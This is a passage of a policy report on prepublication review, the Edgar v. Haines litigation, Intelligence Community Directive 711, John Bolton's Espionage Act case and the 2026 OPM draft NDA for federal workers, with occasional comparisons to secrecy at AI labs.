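He then dismissed both claims. He read *Snepp* as settling that the rules on prior restraint do not apply to people who agreed to review in exchange for access to secrets. The plaintiffs could therefore win only by showing that the systems were unreasonable, and he called reasonableness a "low threshold". He wrote that the allegations about the systems' breadth and inadequacy did "not appear inaccurate or implausible". But he said that a trial judge could not overrule the Supreme Court and that reform was up to Congress or the executive.

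On vagueness, the judge thought the plaintiffs understood the rules well enough and were really complaining about how much the rules covered. In his view, an author who was unsure could ask the agency. Oddly, he supported this by citing the complaint's account of Fallon's 2016 inquiry, when the review office had told Fallon that review was voluntary.

For comparison, Hazel cited an earlier case about a law that barred telecommunications firms from revealing that the FBI had demanded information from them. The judges in that case had refused to treat the firms like former CIA officers, because the firms had no dealings with the government until it ordered them to keep quiet. Like the firms, most AI researchers have never asked the government for access to anything, so a law that made them submit their papers to an agency could not rest on *Snepp* alone.

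The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, supported by two law professors who had served as national security officials. The *Brief of Professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway as Amici Curiae* suggested that *Snepp* was obsolete because review had grown so much since 1980. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellees* (2020) replied that only the Supreme Court could decide that. It also defended the breadth of the rules, arguing that an agency cannot check authors' judgment if it sees only what they already think is secret.

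The plaintiffs said there was no evidence that, without review, former employees would reveal much by mistake. The government answered that reviewers had found classified information in the plaintiffs' own manuscripts. It added that the plaintiffs did not claim every deletion was wrong, although Fallon had claimed this about the deletions from his book. The government was also assuming that the reviewers were right. CIA officials agreed with Immerman that some deletions from his manuscript were unnecessary, and most of the deleted text was restored after he appealed. They insisted on the remaining deletions, so his case is consistent with reviewers catching some real secrets along with a lot of harmless material.

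In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) ruled for the government on behalf of all three judges. He wrote that by signing their agreements voluntarily, the plaintiffs had given up their First Amendment right to challenge the duty to submit their writing for review, and "for the most part, that could end the matter". He still considered their objections. Because the Supreme Court had called the government's interest in secrecy compelling in *Snepp*, he only had to decide whether review was a reasonable and effective way to serve that interest.

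He compared review to a funnel. A wide range of writing enters at the top because it might contain secrets, and the agency removes only the small amount that does. Review could therefore cover a lot of harmless writing without banning it. He accepted that it could also cover people who never held a clearance, since a junior employee might still come across something sensitive.

The comparison makes review look less burdensome than it is. An author whose work contains no secrets still has to wait for the agency to clear it, and for a newspaper article the wait can be as bad as a refusal. Reviewers can also delete unclassified material. The deletion standards that Niemeyer approved included a Defense Department rule that protects "controlled unclassified information", as well as unclassified facts that could expose a secret when combined.

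The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket on Certpool, a website that tracks such requests, lists supporting briefs from Goldsmith and Hathaway, former national security officials, and a group of media organisations. The Court refused on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* case page. A refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the Fourth Circuit's ruling, but it left that ruling in place. The Fourth Circuit covers Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters, and Maryland, where the NSA does.

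### A book under the 2024 directive

The congressional intelligence committees had told the director of national intelligence in 2017 to write a single review policy for all the agencies. Avril Haines, the director named in the case, signed one, Intelligence Community Directive 711, on 12 July 2024. Its text is available together with a later memo, ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews*.

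Suppose a former CIA analyst has written a book that touches on joint work with the NSA. She must submit it to the CIA, the agency that last employed her, before she shows it to any outsider, even her own lawyer. A congressional aide or a contractor would have to find out which agency had sponsored their clearance. The CIA must promptly acknowledge receiving the book and give her the name of a contact and the deadlines that apply.

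The CIA then has 15 days to refer the manuscript to the NSA, and the NSA has 45 days to reply. If the NSA is late, it must tell the CIA every 30 days that it is still working on the review. The CIA must tell the author about the referral and, unless this would expose intelligence sources or methods, name the other agency. Fallon never got that much information. Only people needed for the review may read the manuscript, and outside specialists should see no more of it than they need.

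The target for the whole process is 90 calendar days from receipt, so a book should take about three months. The target for shorter works is 30 business days, or about six weeks, and agencies should handle urgent items, such as a letter to the editor, as quickly as they can. If any review takes longer than 30 business days, the agency must explain the delay to the author and update her every four weeks.

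At the end of the review, she receives one written response that covers both agencies. It must show which passages she may publish unchanged, which she must change, and which she may not publish. Before then, she should have had a chance to identify official disclosures that support her case. Agencies must also let their reviewers help her reword a passage so that it is no longer classified.

If she disagrees, she has 60 business days to appeal in writing. She must identify the disputed passages and supply her sources or other evidence that the information is not classified. A different official decides the appeal and aims to do so within another 30 business days. If both reviews met their targets and she appealed on the day of the refusal, she would have a final answer about nineteen weeks after submitting the book. If she took all 60 business days to appeal, it would take about seven months.

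Agencies face no consequences for missing a target. The directive tells them to "strive" to finish on time and creates no right that authors can enforce in court. Edgar's 94-day review would have been four days late under these rules, and Fallon's would have been 143 days late. Just Security called the lack of firm deadlines a "fatal flaw" and noted that some agencies already had stricter targets than the new ones.

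The directive does help authors in other ways. An agency may no longer take administrative action against someone for publishing what it approved. The Justice Department could still prosecute, but it would probably take the approval into account. All agencies must now have an appeals process. According to Just Security, at least half had none in their policies before. People who signed older agreements can ask to replace them with versions that match the new rules.

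### Putting the directive into practice

Agencies had 180 days, until 8 January 2025, to bring their policies and future agreements into line. ODNI's chief operating officer was due to report to the director on progress in July 2025 and again in July 2026. Each agency must also keep a searchable record of every submission, with its length, the dates of any referrals and the outcome, and send figures to ODNI every year. ODNI must oversee an audit of each agency at least once every five years. These records would show how long reviews take much better than a handful of lawsuits can.

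ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in April 2026, so it had survived a change of administration. The listing does not show how many agencies had rewritten their policies or were meeting the targets. The later memo, which has a 2025 reference number, indicates that the change was not entirely smooth. Some people had read the central test for what to submit as covering practically everything, and ODNI sent the heads of the intelligence agencies an explanation.

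### What a "fully-informed person" would submit

Under that test, authors must submit anything that a "fully-informed person" with access to classified intelligence might reasonably think contains or derives from such intelligence. For many people this duty is much lighter than before. ODNI's earlier policy covered any publication that discussed the agency, the intelligence agencies in general or national security.

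Goldsmith and Hathaway thought the test was impossible to apply. No author knows everything that bears on whether a fact is classified, so no author can tell what a fully informed person would conclude. They preferred to ask whether the writing might reasonably contain or derive from classified information. An article in Just Security read the directive more generously, taking the imaginary person to know the intelligence they had access to, but not necessarily every fact the government has. The two tests would then be nearly the same. The article urged the director to confirm this reading.

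The memo largely did so. ODNI described the imaginary person as a clearance holder who has the relevant information and understands intelligence work and classification. An author who believes a text is unclassified should still submit it if they think such a person might reasonably disagree. The memo gives the example of a former officer who wants to explain how the government may have carried out an operation it has officially acknowledged. The officer should submit the explanation if an informed professional might think the acknowledgement did not cover it. An author who only repeats what the government has acknowledged doesn't have to submit the text.

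The new test is clearer, but former officers must still predict what a better-informed colleague would think. In *Snepp*, the Supreme Court justified review on the ground that former officers cannot reliably make that prediction. In practice, the new test means fewer submissions but somewhat less certainty. It probably would not have helped Immerman much, because he relied partly on newspapers, and the memo's example of safe material is an official acknowledgement.

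The agencies treat press reports differently because an author who cites them can seem to confirm a secret by virtue of a former position. Under its regulation, the CIA takes into account that information is available in public sources, but it can still forbid an author to cite them for this reason. The Fourth Circuit had accepted the same worry in *Knopf*. It is less convincing in a case like Goodman's, where the author had no inside knowledge of the subject, although readers would not necessarily have known that.

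If an AI lab adopted a similar test, a former researcher would have to guess what the lab's current staff still regard as secret, possibly years after last seeing the work. Other labs publish often, so what counts as secret could change from month to month.

### Who should have to submit

The Knight Institute has proposed a simpler way to narrow prepublication review. Review would be compulsory only for people who had held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) within the past ten years. Everyone else could still request a review and could still go to prison for publishing secrets. The argument is that prior restraint is too severe for less sensitive information, and that most secrets matter less after a decade. Goldsmith and Hathaway support the proposal.

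Bhagwati, who was cleared only to the Secret level, would never have been covered. Goodman lost his clearance when he left government in 2006, so his duty would have ended in 2016. Edgar's would have ended in 2023.

The U.S. Department of Justice objected that releasing even Confidential information could, by definition, damage national security, and that the government has an interest in protecting all of it. It also rejected the idea that review should cover only what people learned on the job. People misremember where they learned things, so an author may sincerely attribute to a newspaper something he first read in a classified file.

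This shows why the information needs protecting, but not that compulsory review is the only way to protect it. The government already leaves many decisions about protecting such information to the people who sign SF 312. In its memo, ODNI acknowledged that the government depends every day on current and former staff to keep secrets without supervision. Still, the directive did not adopt the Knight proposal, and it applies to anyone who has handled classified intelligence under an intelligence agency's sponsorship, however long ago.

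A ten-year limit would release some information that is still dangerous, such as the identity of an informant who is still alive. A fixed limit would be less risky for an AI lab because many of its secrets go out of date much sooner.

### Deadlines, reasons and scope

Critics have also suggested making the deadlines enforceable. The Knight Institute would allow three days for anything under 1,500 words, fourteen days for up to 10,000 words, and thirty days for longer manuscripts. Some experts would treat a missed deadline as permission to publish, while others would only stop the agency from taking administrative action against an author who then published.

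Automatic permission would put a lot of pressure on agencies to hire reviewers, but it could also release a real secret because a reviewer was away. Under the CIA's regulation, long or complicated texts may take more than the usual 30 days, and a book that concerns several agencies is harder to check than an opinion piece. The second proposal seems safer because an author who knew that a passage was classified would still face prosecution, but that risk would also give authors less confidence.

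Delay also appeals to officials because an agency has to identify secrets in the text if it refuses permission, but not if it just takes a long time to decide. Just Security argued that this makes political interference easier, and gave John Bolton's memoir as an example.

Authors also want to know why a passage must be removed. Agencies must record their reasons for each decision, but the directive does not require them to tell the author. Someone who appeals may therefore have to argue that a sentence is harmless without knowing why the reviewer objected to it. A full explanation could sometimes reveal more than the sentence itself, but that would not be true of every deletion, and many authors once held the clearances needed to hear the explanation in private.

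Another dispute concerns sensitive but unclassified information. Reviewers who find information that other laws restrict, such as private details about a person, may tell the author and "request its removal". An article in Just Security accepts such warnings but raises the concern that agencies would refuse permission to publish until the author complied. Courts have accepted review as a way to protect national security, so the article argues that the government should enforce privacy and copyright laws after publication, as it does for everyone else.

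Casey made a related complaint about official discretion in a 2015 law review note, and the directive partly addresses it. Agencies must now keep reviews free from "political or policy bias" and limit who reads a manuscript. But political appointees may still take part, and a court is the only outside body to which an author can appeal.

### Whether review discourages writing and recruitment

The best evidence that review deters people from writing comes from the authors' own accounts. Fallon said he had turned down invitations to write about breaking news because he could not get permission in time, and was unsure whether he would write another book. Immerman had dropped ideas for articles about his own research. Goodman left information about Gina Haspel, then the CIA's director, out of a manuscript because he expected it to cause trouble with the reviewers, even though he had learned it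 as a member of the public.

Both courts found these accounts plausible enough for the case to proceed, which is a modest standard, and neither was trying to measure how much writing the country had lost. The plaintiffs had kept publishing, and they mostly describe changes in what they wrote and when. The effect was strongest on short, topical pieces, where a former insider's knowledge may be most useful to the public and a delay of a few weeks makes the piece worthless.

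Delay can also make secrets less safe. Some authors give up on review and publish without permission, as Goodman did with his articles. The agency then loses the chance to catch the accidental disclosures that review is meant to prevent.

There is also some evidence that prepublication review hurts recruitment. The Just Security article said that one of its writers had declined national security jobs because lifelong review would have restricted later writing too much, and claimed that many others had done the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which supported the plaintiffs, told Hazel that long delays discourage experts from joining the government. Neither gave a count, so it is hard to say how many people the agencies lose this way. They are probably academics and others who write for a living, who make up a small part of an intelligence agency's workforce. Such people would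 make up a much larger part of a frontier AI lab's workforce, since many researchers there have built their careers on published papers.

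## The prosecution of John Bolton

Prepublication review and the forfeiture of earnings depend on signed agreements, but criminal prosecution, which can lead to prison, does not. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019, has faced all three. His memoir went through a disputed review, the government sued him over the memoir, and in June 2026 he pleaded guilty to a crime under the Espionage Act. The crime concerned private notes, and none of the secrets in the charges appeared in the published book.

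### The fight over the memoir

Bolton left the White House after falling out with Trump and wrote *The Room Where It Happened*, which portrayed the president as badly misinformed about foreign policy. He submitted it for review to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body whose staff he had led. The NSC concluded that the manuscript contained a significant amount of classified information, and a career official spent months working on it with Bolton. His lawyers have said he went ahead with the book after this official told him no classified information was left, according to the Associated Press report *Bolton pleads not guilty in Justice Department case accusing him of sharing government secrets* (2025). Political appointees then reopened the review, and Bolton published in 2020 without waiting for final clearance.

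The Justice Department asked a federal court in Washington to block publication of the book. Judge Royce Lamberth refused because the publisher had already distributed it, writing that "the damage is done". He also criticised Bolton for publishing without final clearance, which he said raised "grave national security concerns". Both remarks appear in *The John Bolton indictment probably counts as a media leak case*, an article by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief in the lawsuit.

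That left the government with a claim for the book's earnings through a constructive trust, the remedy it had won against Snepp. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation into Bolton's handling of classified information. It dropped both the lawsuit and the investigation in 2021, after President Biden took office, according to Reason's *Trump's DOJ Indicts John Bolton for Leaking Classified Information* (2025). In settling the lawsuit, Bolton agreed to return any classified material he had.

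The parties settled before a court made a final ruling on whether the second review had found real secrets or had merely delayed an embarrassing book. Bolton had relied on an official's word that the text contained no classified information, while the government held that he needed final clearance. The 2024 intelligence directive, which forbids political bias in reviews, would not have resolved the dispute, because it covers the intelligence agencies and the NSC is not one.

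### The notes he sent to his family

While he was national security adviser, Bolton wrote what he called diary entries. He typed up his handwritten notes and sent them to two relatives through a commercial messaging app and personal email accounts. A person familiar with the case told the Associated Press that the relatives were his wife and daughter. Neither was allowed to see classified information. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 pages, only some of which contained secrets.

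Those secrets included foreign adversaries' military plans, covert US operations, and intelligence about foreign leaders from human sources and intercepted communications, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*. Some were classified Top Secret and some were sensitive compartmented information. After sending one document, Bolton told his relatives not to talk about it.

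After Bolton left office, a hacker whom US authorities believe to be linked to Iran broke into his personal email. Bolton's representative reported this to the FBI in July 2021, but neither Bolton nor the representative told the agents that the account held national defence information. The following month Bolton received a message, apparently from the hacker, threatening to release "the expurgated sections of your book" from the emails.

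FBI agents searched John Bolton's home in Maryland in August 2025 and took paper and electronic files. On 16 October a grand jury indicted him on eight counts of transmitting national defence information and ten of retaining it. According to RCFP, seven of the eight transmissions took place while Bolton was in office, and the last came five days after he left. Only the retention charges run up to the 2025 search. CBS News' *John Bolton pleads not guilty to charges of mishandling classified information* described the sharing as lasting seven years, which is longer than the period the indictment gives for the transmissions.

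### How the notes relate to the book

Prosecutors said Bolton shared the notes for possible use in his memoir, and the indictment refers to "bookwriting". His lawyers said he was keeping a record for historians. These explanations are compatible, since a diary can serve both purposes.

It is less clear whether the secrets in the charges were ever in the manuscript. The indictment says that the NSC found classified information in the draft that had to be removed, and that none of the secrets in the charges appeared in the published book. RCFP infers that the draft contained some of the same material and that the reviewers removed it, but acknowledges that the indictment is unclear. The hacker's message fits that reading, though the hacker was making a threat and had reason to exaggerate.

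At the plea hearing, prosecutors said that the book contained no classified information, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Trump adviser-turned-critic John Bolton pleads guilty to mishandling classified documents*. This is hard to reconcile with the government's attempt to ban the book in 2020, when it argued that the book risked disclosing secrets. But even if the government was wrong about the book in 2020, Bolton could still have committed a crime with his notes. Reason reported that, according to CNN's sources, the criminal case grew out of a long investigation of his email account, separate from the one about the book.

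If RCFP's reading is right, prepublication review worked as intended on the manuscript. It could not have stopped Bolton from sending the notes to his family, because he did so before he had a manuscript to submit.

### What the Espionage Act requires

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, before the modern classification system existed. The provisions used against Bolton protect information "relating to the national defense" and do not mention classification. In practice, national defense information and classified information overlap heavily, and RCFP suggests treating them as the same thing in this case. But classification alone does not prove the offence. In 1988, the Fourth Circuit ruled in the case of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent secret satellite photographs to a British magazine. The court approved a narrower definition for juries, which required that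 the government had closely held the information and that its disclosure was potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy.

The charges against Bolton came under two neighbouring subsections of the Act.

| | Section 793(d) | Section 793(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Charges against Bolton | Counts 1 to 8 | Counts 9 to 18 |
| Whom it covers | A person with lawful access to national defence information | A person who has such information without authorisation |
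| What the person must have done | Wilfully passed it to somebody not entitled to receive it | Wilfully kept it and failed to hand it to an official entitled to receive it |
| Maximum penalty | Ten years in prison per count | Ten years in prison per count |

The counts against Bolton under Section 793(e) charged him with keeping information, though the section can also cover passing it on. All 18 counts against him together carried a theoretical maximum of 180 years in prison.

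Both subsections require wilfulness. The instructions that the Fourth Circuit approved in Morison's case defined this as acting deliberately and intending to do something the law forbids. Carelessness is not enough, but the person does not have to want to harm the country, so an official who only wants to write an accurate memoir can act wilfully. When a charge concerns information itself and not a document or note, the Act also requires that the person had reason to believe the information could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

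Prosecutors also do not have to show that the information reached a foreign power. Working for a foreign government is a separate and more serious offence. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, charged him both with two counts of unlawful retention under section 793(e) and with conspiring to gather or deliver defence information to aid a foreign government. Bolton was not charged with aiding a foreign government, even though a foreign hacker apparently obtained his emails.

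None of these offences depends on an NDA. The duty comes from the statute, so it binds people who never signed anything, and an agency cannot waive it by releasing someone from a contract. Bolton's agreements were still useful to the prosecution as evidence of what he knew. The indictment recorded that he had signed several to get his clearance. It also mentioned the secure facility the government installed in his home and removed after he left, and quoted his public statements about handling secrets. An official who has signed such forms and publicly criticised others for carelessness will struggle to convince a jury that he did not know the rules.

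A company's NDA with its staff could similarly be evidence of knowledge. But a contract cannot turn a company's secrets into national defence information, so these provisions would not normally cover an ordinary leak of unclassified AI research to a rival.

### The guilty plea

Espionage Act trials are awkward for the government because they could expose secret evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act reduces this risk. It lets prosecutors ask a judge, in private, for permission to withhold classified documents from the defence or provide summaries instead. It also requires both sides to settle before trial which secrets they may use in court.

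Much of the case against Bolton consisted of steps to protect classified material, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Bolton*. Judge Theodore Chuang issued a protective order for the material in November 2025. In February 2026 he held a closed hearing, with only one side present, under the part of the law on withholding documents. Prosecutors filed a second secret request in May, and five weeks later the case ended in a plea. Bolton's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said the plea had spared the government a case that could expose more sensitive information.

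On 26 June 2026 Bolton pleaded guilty to Count 12, one of the retention charges, which concerned classified information in a diary entry, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Bolton pleads guilty to one count of mishandling classified information* (2026). He also agreed that a prosecutor's summary of the wider case, including the messages to his relatives, was accurate, and told the judge he was sorry, according to CBS News' *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty to retaining classified information*. Lowell had said at Bolton's arraignment the previous October that the diaries were unclassified.

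Bolton agreed to pay a fine of $2.25 million, do up to 100 hours of community service and answer intelligence officials' questions about the information. The conviction also bars him and his survivors from collecting his federal pension. The Washington Examiner reported that the fine nearly equalled the memoir's sales. If that figure refers to Bolton's own earnings, the government recovered roughly the sum it had stopped seeking in 2021, although the published book was not part of the offence.

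The agreement recommended at most five years in prison, half the legal maximum for one count. Chuang did not have to follow the recommendation, but Bolton could withdraw his plea if the judge imposed a longer sentence or a larger fine (Kunzelman, 2026, *Ex-national security adviser John Bolton pleads guilty to illegally retaining classified information*).

At the end of October, prosecutors asked for the full five years, arguing that Bolton had abused his access for personal gain, to write a book, and that the hack had delivered secrets to an adversary. His lawyers asked for probation, citing his remorse and four decades of public service. They also called the case the first classified information prosecution, to their knowledge, for keeping a private diary, a description that omits what he put in the diary, where he kept it and whom he sent it to.

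The defence also said that Bolton had misread a records law that allows personal diaries. *Prosecutors Rebut Bolton's Bid For Probation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that prosecutors said this contradicted his plea. Bolton had admitted that he acted wilfully, as the Act requires, and someone who sincerely thinks the law allows him to keep his notes has not wilfully broken it. A judge could still treat some confusion about the rules as a reason for a lighter sentence.

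The court first set sentencing for 28 October, then moved it to 4 December 2026. The Associated Press described the two sides' requests ahead of that hearing in *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton to be sentenced for sending classified material to relatives*, published by WSOC-TV. Chuang had not yet sentenced Bolton at that point.

### Whether politics drove the case

When the grand jury indicted him, Bolton said that Trump was using the Justice Department to punish an enemy with charges that distorted the facts or that prosecutors had previously declined to bring. He had grounds for suspicion. Early in his second term, Trump signed an order that barred Bolton from receiving a security clearance and cited Bolton's book as evidence that he was dangerous. Bolton was the third prominent critic of the president to face charges within a few weeks, after the former FBI director James Comey and the New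 York attorney general Letitia James. Trump called Bolton "a bad guy" on the day of the indictment, and after the plea he wrote that he hoped the courts would deal with Bolton harshly.

The origins of the case suggest that it was not politically motivated. The investigation began before Trump returned to office, and career national security prosecutors signed the indictment. In the Comey and James cases, by contrast, Trump's chosen prosecutor brought charges despite the concerns of career staff. Both cases faltered after a judge found that this prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed, according to JURIST's *John Bolton pleads guilty to retaining classified information*. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, also denied any political motive, but his denial is weaker evidence because he was a Trump appointee.

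Bolton never tested his accusation in court. To have charges dismissed for selective prosecution, a defendant must show that the government did not prosecute similar offenders and that it chose him for an improper reason. Chuang extended the deadline for such motions five times. The public docket shows none from Bolton before he pleaded guilty, although some entries are sealed.

The facts Bolton admitted make it very hard to argue that prosecutors invented the offence, but they do not show that other officials would have been treated the same way. RCFP thinks the closest comparison is David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, who allegedly shared notebooks containing highly classified information with his biographer. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to a single misdemeanour under a different law and did not go to prison. A hacker got into Bolton's account, and Congress has since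 made Petraeus's offence a felony. These are reasons for treating Bolton more severely, but they may not explain the whole gap, since he initially faced 18 felony counts. Trump himself had faced charges over classified documents he took home from the White House, and that case ended in 2024 without a trial.

An ordinary investigation probably found a real crime. It is much less certain that a different administration would have brought charges or asked for five years. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board called the prosecution vengeful and urged Chuang to spare Bolton prison, according to Raw Story's *WSJ torches Trump DOJ as years of 'political vengeance' could end in foe's sentencing* (2026).

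This doubt affects how well prosecution works as a deterrent. A Justice Department official said the plea should send a message to others entrusted with secrets. Officials who think Bolton was punished for his notes will be more careful with their own, but those who think he was punished for criticising the president may decide it is safer to stay quiet, even about matters that are not secret. The Washington Monthly had made a similar complaint about the government's decision to sue Snepp.

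### What the prosecutors had to work with

Bolton's case was unusually easy to prove because each count referred to a particular document, so prosecutors could tell the court exactly which information he had mishandled and why it mattered. In *Knopf*, by contrast, CIA officials had struggled to show who had classified most of the passages they wanted to remove. It would be much harder to charge a former official with passing on his general understanding of how an agency works, because the government would have to separate secrets from ordinary expertise.

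The prosecutors also had messages showing when Bolton had sent each document and to whom, and the FBI found the retained files in his home. Bolton had learned many of the secrets in meetings and briefings. If he had only remembered them, the government would have had nothing to seize, and it is hard to see how he could have been guilty of failing to return them. Telling his family about them in conversation could still have been a crime, but proving it would have required a recording or a witness.

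Even with such evidence, somebody in government has to decide to prosecute. In 2021, the Justice Department dropped its investigation of Bolton's handling of classified information, and his representative told the FBI about the hack. Lowell says the FBI already knew about the diaries then. The indictment came four years later, under another president. An agency that wants to punish a former employee can refer the matter to the Justice Department, but neither the agency nor a private company can bring the charges itself.

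The case also came too late to protect the information. Bolton sent his notes in 2018 and 2019, the hacker had broken in by 2021, and Bolton pleaded guilty in 2026.

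## The 2026 draft secrecy agreement for all federal employees

Most of the agreements described so far bind people who handle classified information. In May 2026 the Trump administration's Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published a similar draft NDA that any federal agency could use for new and existing staff. The government employs about two million people. The vast majority of civil servants do routine, unclassified work and sign no NDA, according to a former federal lawyer interviewed for NPR's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026).

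### What the draft covers

The Office of Personnel Management published the notice, *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), in the Federal Register on 27 May. It defines confidential government information as "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information". Its examples include internal agency operations, personnel matters, procurement, and "pre-decisional or deliberative material", meaning drafts and discussions from before an agency makes a decision. The definition ends with the words "not currently publicly available and should not be disclosed under applicable law".

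The agreement's scope depends on whether those last words qualify the whole definition or only the final example. If they qualify all of it, staff would be promising to protect only information that some law already makes secret. Otherwise the agreement would cover almost anything an agency has not published. The draft form also applies to information "whether or not marked as such", according to a Bloomberg editorial reprinted as The Korea Times' *Signing paperwork won't stop government leaks* (2026). Signers therefore could not rely on markings to tell them what is covered, as people who handle classified documents usually can.

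Employees would also promise to tell their agency if they learned that someone else was disclosing such information (Maurer, 2026, *White House Proposes Governmentwide NDA for Federal Workers*). After leaving, they would need "written permission from an authorized agency official" to speak about it (Daniels, 2026, *Trump administration proposes governmentwide NDAs*). This resembles prepublication review, except that it covers unclassified information.

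Accounts differ on how long the duty would last. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* gives five years after leaving government, while IBTimes UK's *Trump's New NDA Proposal Could Punish Federal Workers Who Speak to Journalists* describes it as indefinite. The legal advocacy groups Protect Democracy (2026) and Democracy Forward (2026) also give five years in a joint objection filed with other organisations, but they quote a clause calling the duty a "continuing personal obligation" that does not end when the signer changes employer. This clause may explain why the accounts differ.

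The penalties go up to "removal and debarment from future Federal employment or contractor status", along with civil and criminal penalties, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration demands federal worker NDAs in new crackdown on leaks*. The signer also assigns to the government "all royalties, remunerations, and emoluments" from a disclosure, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Government Floats NDAs for Employees in Leak Crackdown*. The government could therefore claim the earnings of a former tax official or park manager much as it claimed Snepp's.

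Another clause would make it easier for an agency to get an injunction before someone discloses anything. The employee would agree that a breach, or even a threatened breach, would cause the agency irreparable harm, which anyone seeking an injunction normally has to prove. Democracy Forward and its partners note that the agency could also seek an order without proving actual damages.

OPM expects to let each agency choose whether to use the form, but employees might have much less choice about signing it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered OPM to revise its rules on "suitability", the government's judgment of whether someone's character and conduct make them fit for a federal job. The revised rules were to take account of a refusal to certify compliance with nondisclosure obligations. In its notice, OPM asked the public what agencies should do about people who refused to sign, and whether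 the form made clear if signing was voluntary or mandatory.

### Why OPM wants it

OPM argued that a standard form would make practice more consistent, protect information better and inform staff of their existing duties. It blamed federal employees for leaks about planned immigration raids in 2025 and about the US raid on Venezuela before it took place in early 2026. It also cited the release of personal details of about 4,500 staff at ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. OPM noted that the Supreme Court adopted NDAs for its own staff after somebody leaked a draft of its 2022 abortion decision.

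Other rules already forbid the most dangerous of these leaks, so they do little to justify a new agreement. Plans for a secret military raid would normally be classified, and the Privacy Act restricts the release of personal records. NPR noted that OPM did not mention Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of a group chat to disclose plans for a strike on Yemen.

The agreement would further protect internal policy documents. OPM complained that leaks of drafts and of comments between agencies discourage officials from giving candid advice. The concern is reasonable, but the news reports OPM cited were about its own plans to change performance management and to gain broader authority to fire federal employees, which the public and the workforce had good reason to want to know about.

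OPM also said the draft "does not create new substantive restrictions" on speech. That is hard to reconcile with the royalties clause, since most civil servants have never signed away such earnings. OPM based its claim partly on federal ethics rules, which it said prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of nonpublic information. But its footnote describes a narrower prohibition, which bars employees from using such information to further their private interests.

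Five law professors, including Arnow-Richman and Fenster, argued in *Comment on OPM's Confidential Government Information* that another contract would have limited value because so many laws already protect sensitive information. They also thought it could discourage lawful disclosures.

### Whether *Snepp* extends to unclassified information

Protect Democracy and Democracy Forward argue that the draft is an unconstitutional prior restraint because former employees would have to ask an official before speaking. The government's best reply is *Snepp*, in which the Supreme Court enforced such a duty against a former CIA officer. The two groups acknowledge in a footnote that the Supreme Court has not applied its full prior restraint test to government employees.

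However, the Court's reasons in *Snepp*, such as the need to protect intelligence sources, were specific to intelligence work. An agency that manages parks or student loans cannot give those reasons. In *Marchetti*, the Fourth Circuit would not enforce an oath about the CIA's operations, staff and budget when the information was unclassified. OPM's examples are similar to the subjects of that oath.

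*Edgar* helps the government more, because the Fourth Circuit let reviewers protect some unclassified information. But the case concerned a Defense Department rule, and staff at most civilian agencies are much less likely to come across anything sensitive to national security.

Outside national security, courts weigh public employees' interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. The objectors rely on *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union*, in which the Supreme Court in 1995 struck down a ban on federal employees accepting fees for speeches and articles. When a rule discourages a large group from speaking at all, the government must show that the speech would harm its operations enough to outweigh the interests of the speakers and their audiences. The comparison with OPM's draft is imperfect because the draft concerns information employees learned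 at work, while most of the speech in the 1995 case had nothing to do with the employees' jobs.

The objectors also cite *Lane v. Franks*, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose its protection merely because the speaker learned the information in a public job. Lane had testified in court, however, and the justices noted that he had not unnecessarily revealed anything confidential. Neither case settles whether the government can enforce an agreement like this one.

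A lawsuit from Trump's first term might have provided an answer. White House staff had signed NDAs, and the Justice Department sued a former aide to the first lady over an unauthorised memoir. The next administration quickly dropped the case, according to The Korea Times.

The result would probably depend on what the person had disclosed. The government could punish an employee who revealed someone's tax return, because a statute forbids it. It would have a much weaker case against a former employee who described how an agency had reached a decision, especially years later, when the account would be unlikely to disrupt the office. A court might strike down the agreement for covering too much, or it might read the words "under applicable law" as limiting the whole definition. That reading would save the agreement, but the agreement would then add little to existing law.

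### What whistleblower law requires

Federal law protects most government employees from retaliation if they disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a serious danger to public health or safety. FBI and intelligence staff have narrower protections. How much employees may reveal depends on whom they tell. The table is based on the account by Democracy Forward and its partners.

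| Recipient | Unclassified information that no statute makes secret | Unclassified information that a statute makes secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press or the public | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Congress | Protected | Protected | Sometimes protected, under conditions |
| An agency's inspector general | Protected | Protected | Protected |

The law protects an employee who gives a reporter an internal memo showing that managers ignored a safety hazard, if no statute makes the memo secret. An agency cannot remove this protection with its own rule, because the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a prohibition in a regulation does not count as a prohibition in "law".

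The draft instead assumes that employees may disclose only what laws, regulations and agency policies authorise. The objectors are right that this conflicts with the statute. The draft does say that it leaves whistleblower rights unchanged, so a judge would probably side with the employee in this example. But she would have to know that when deciding whether to call the reporter, and she would have signed an agreement that said she needed authorisation.

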